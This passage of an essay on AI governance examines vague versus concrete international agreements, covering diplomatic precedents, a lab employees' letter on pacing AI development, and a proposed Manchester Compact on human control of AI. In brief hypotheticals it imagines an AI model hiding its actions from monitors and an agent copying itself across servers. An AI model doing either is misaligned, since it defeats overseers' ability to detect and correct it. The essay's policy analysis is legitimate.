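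An incompletely theorized agreement leaves out the reasons but keeps the action. It is easy to confuse with an agreement that keeps a principle but leaves out the action. Suppose legislators are considering two sentences:

- "A developer must tell the government within five days if someone steals its model weights."
- "Developers should look after their models responsibly."

Some legislators might vote for the theft rule because they fear foreign spies and others because they fear criminals, but they still agree on the substance: what Hazel, the company with the stolen model, has to do by Saturday. The legislators who endorse "responsibly" may share a value, but under that wording Hazel's lawyers could conclude that it has no duty to report the theft. Only the theft rule has the benefit Sunstein describes.

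Stix and Maas also warn that a sloppy agreement on AI may produce vague principles but no policy. They consider this the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and still get no action. They propose tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

Even a concrete agreement can break down if its supporters have different reasons for it. Suppose a senator who fears mass unemployment and a researcher who fears losing control of AI both vote to cap the size of training runs. Five years later, other researchers show that larger models would be safe. The researcher now wants to lift the cap, but the senator wants to keep it because larger models would replace a million clerks. They had agreed on the trigger and the obligation but not on the condition for lifting the cap, where their different reasons mattered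 most.

Stix and Maas add that an early agreement on one policy may cut short a debate that would have led everyone to prefer another. They recommend such agreements mainly where action is urgent and the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. They admit that judgments about both the urgency and the dispute are open to challenge.

### Deliberate ambiguity in diplomacy

Diplomats sometimes go further and deliberately leave the action itself unclear. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. Chinese leaders could read this as close to acceptance, while American officials could say they had only noted the view. The two governments built up trade and diplomatic relations over the following years without settling the question.

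Leaving a detail open worked less well in UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. The English text called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the text didn't say "the territories", Israel could argue that it didn't have to leave all of them. Arab governments pointed to the French text, which reads more naturally as all the territories. The missing word helped the Council reach a unanimous vote, but the parties argued about it for decades.

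The sentence in the communiqué didn't require anybody to do anything about Taiwan's status, so both readings led to the same conduct for a long time. Resolution 242 called on an army to withdraw, which meant somebody had to decide how far. Two cases can't prove a rule, and the conflicts differed in many other ways, but the cases suggest that ambiguous wording does little harm until somebody has to act on it, and much more after that.

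### Preparing to slow down without slowing down

The July letter from AI company employees shows how openness can widen support. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, identified three choices that made it easier to sign:

- It separated preparing to intervene from intervening now.
- It used "pace" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown".
- It didn't spell out the full threat that some signatories feared.

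People could therefore sign even if they thought the evidence for slowing down was still too weak.

Nobody tested the letter against a stronger version, so we don't know how many signatures its wording gained, but some supporters' views suggest it gained a few. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary, but that "we need a plan for *how*" to do it. Zvi endorsed the letter, but until he learned of the Hugging Face attack, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down as premature. Leo Gao, who wanted a coordinated slowdown, could still have supported a letter demanding an immediate one, but Ball probably wouldn't have.

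OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", a position a company could hold without planning any changes that year.

Even so, most employees didn't sign, which shows that careful wording doesn't guarantee mass support. A count that Zvi reproduced, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates. Many who didn't sign may never have seen the letter or may avoid petitions, so these figures don't show that they opposed it.

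The letter gave no shared reason and didn't specify when anyone should slow down, but its one request was fairly definite. People can want work on pacing tools to begin now whether they expect to need them next year or hope never to need them.

The omission will matter more once the work starts, because different tools suit different kinds of pacing. Suppose the government has $100 million. If it spends everything on tracking chips, it will be well prepared to enforce a limit on large training runs, but not Amodei's waiting period, which would require inspectors to see what a finished model does inside a company. If it divides the money, it will be partly prepared for both. The government would have to choose without guidance from the signatories.

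By the end of November two of them, Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, were backing different mechanisms. Those who favour open wording can see this as a good result, because the letter helped get both men on record in support of pacing and the details followed within months. Sceptics could answer that general agreement on pacing was the easy part, and that neither mechanism yet has as much support as the letter had.

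### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to start with principles too. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on AI, which leaders of the G20 group of large economies would agree when Britain hosts them. Its core principle, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists four guardrails:

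1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts can assess how well companies manage those risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for instance in science and medicine.

Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI law.

Governments that disagree about much could all sign this list. The laws of California, New York and the EU could all count as making developers report incidents, but only the EU's would clearly require a report about Hazel's stolen model. A government could endorse the third guardrail whether it meant the White House accord's auditor or Amodei's embedded evaluator, but only the evaluator's report could lead an agency to block a model.

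Governments that accept the control principle could still disagree about whether a model meets it. Suppose a company can shut a model down at any time, but its monitors miss a third of the model's attempts to hide what it is doing. One government may conclude that people are in control because the switch works, while another may conclude that they aren't because the company wouldn't always know when to use it. The four guardrails don't specify a body to settle such disagreements, or a consequence for a country that ignores its decision.

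Some past practice supports starting this way. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. The documents kept a cooperative tone on AI through a pandemic and a war, and each presidency built on its predecessors' work. The group's 2019 AI principles were explicitly non-binding, which probably helped governments with very different political systems accept them. A compact with enforcement would therefore be a large change for the G20.

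Vague wording can't win over a government that rejects the principle. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Reuters reported in November that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. A compact that let each country define control might meet that condition more easily than one with an international inspector.

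The British plan does include a way to add detail. In September, Burnham said Britain would seek a single set of global principles and standards, klaipeda.diena.lt reported. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, almost a year before the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The principles will have been a useful first step if governments negotiate over those standards, but if they sign the principles and only "welcome" the standards, they will have agreed on little that a developer must do.

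The plan's other weakness is that the summit comes nearly a year after Burnham's announcement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he acknowledged the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

### When to settle the details

The main objection to open wording is that it postpones disputes, often until people have to act quickly. For example, officials who have agreed to intervene if humans lose control would have to argue about what "control" means while an agent is copying itself from server to server.

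A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *V* be the value of having the agreement and *c* the chance that arguing about a detail now would destroy it. Let *q* be the chance that a case turning on that detail arises before anyone settles it, and *L* the loss if it does. Leaving the detail open is better when

*qL* < *cV*.

Suppose *V* and *L* are both 100 and *c* is 30%, so the expected loss from arguing now is 30. If *q*, the chance that the case will arise first, is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is only 10, and it is better to wait. If *q* is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 50, and it is better to argue now even though the agreement might collapse. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but faster AI progress raises *q*, so a drafter who was right to leave something open in 2023 could be wrong to leave it open in 2026.

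The chance of agreement can change over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent, which favours waiting. But companies' interests can become more fixed over the same period, as the changes to xAI's and OpenAI's safety frameworks suggest. A company that doesn't yet know whether a rule will stop its next model has less reason to fight over the wording than one whose model is nearly finished.

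This suggests leaving some details open and settling others early. Some depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as the perplexity score at which a dangerous ability appears. A number chosen today might be badly wrong, and people with the same goals would be willing to change it next year. Other details depend mainly on who gets power over whom, such as who decides that a threshold has been crossed and whether a company may overrule that finding. More research won't settle those questions, and they will probably be harder to negotiate once everyone can see who stands to lose.

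An accepted decider also makes it safer to leave other details open. The American constitution bans "unreasonable" searches without defining the word, and police and suspects constantly disagree about it, but courts settle each case. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those courts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, argues that no single organisation controls the whole chain from computing power to deployment, and that even an agreement among the leading labs wouldn't bind them. If such an agreement leaves a detail open, each lab will decide it for itself, as Alder and Birch did.

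Naming a decider may reduce public support less than drafters fear. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, having governments rather than firms write the rules changed choices by only about 3 points, and slightly increased support overall. Climate agreements became more popular when an independent commission monitored them. Companies and governments would be much harder to persuade, because they would have to obey the decider.

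For the Manchester Compact, governments could agree on who will judge whether people still control an AI system, and let technical experts set the tests and revise them every year. Burnham would probably lose some signatures by naming a judge, perhaps including that of the United States. He could keep those signatures by leaving the judge out, but each government would then decide for itself whether people were still in control.
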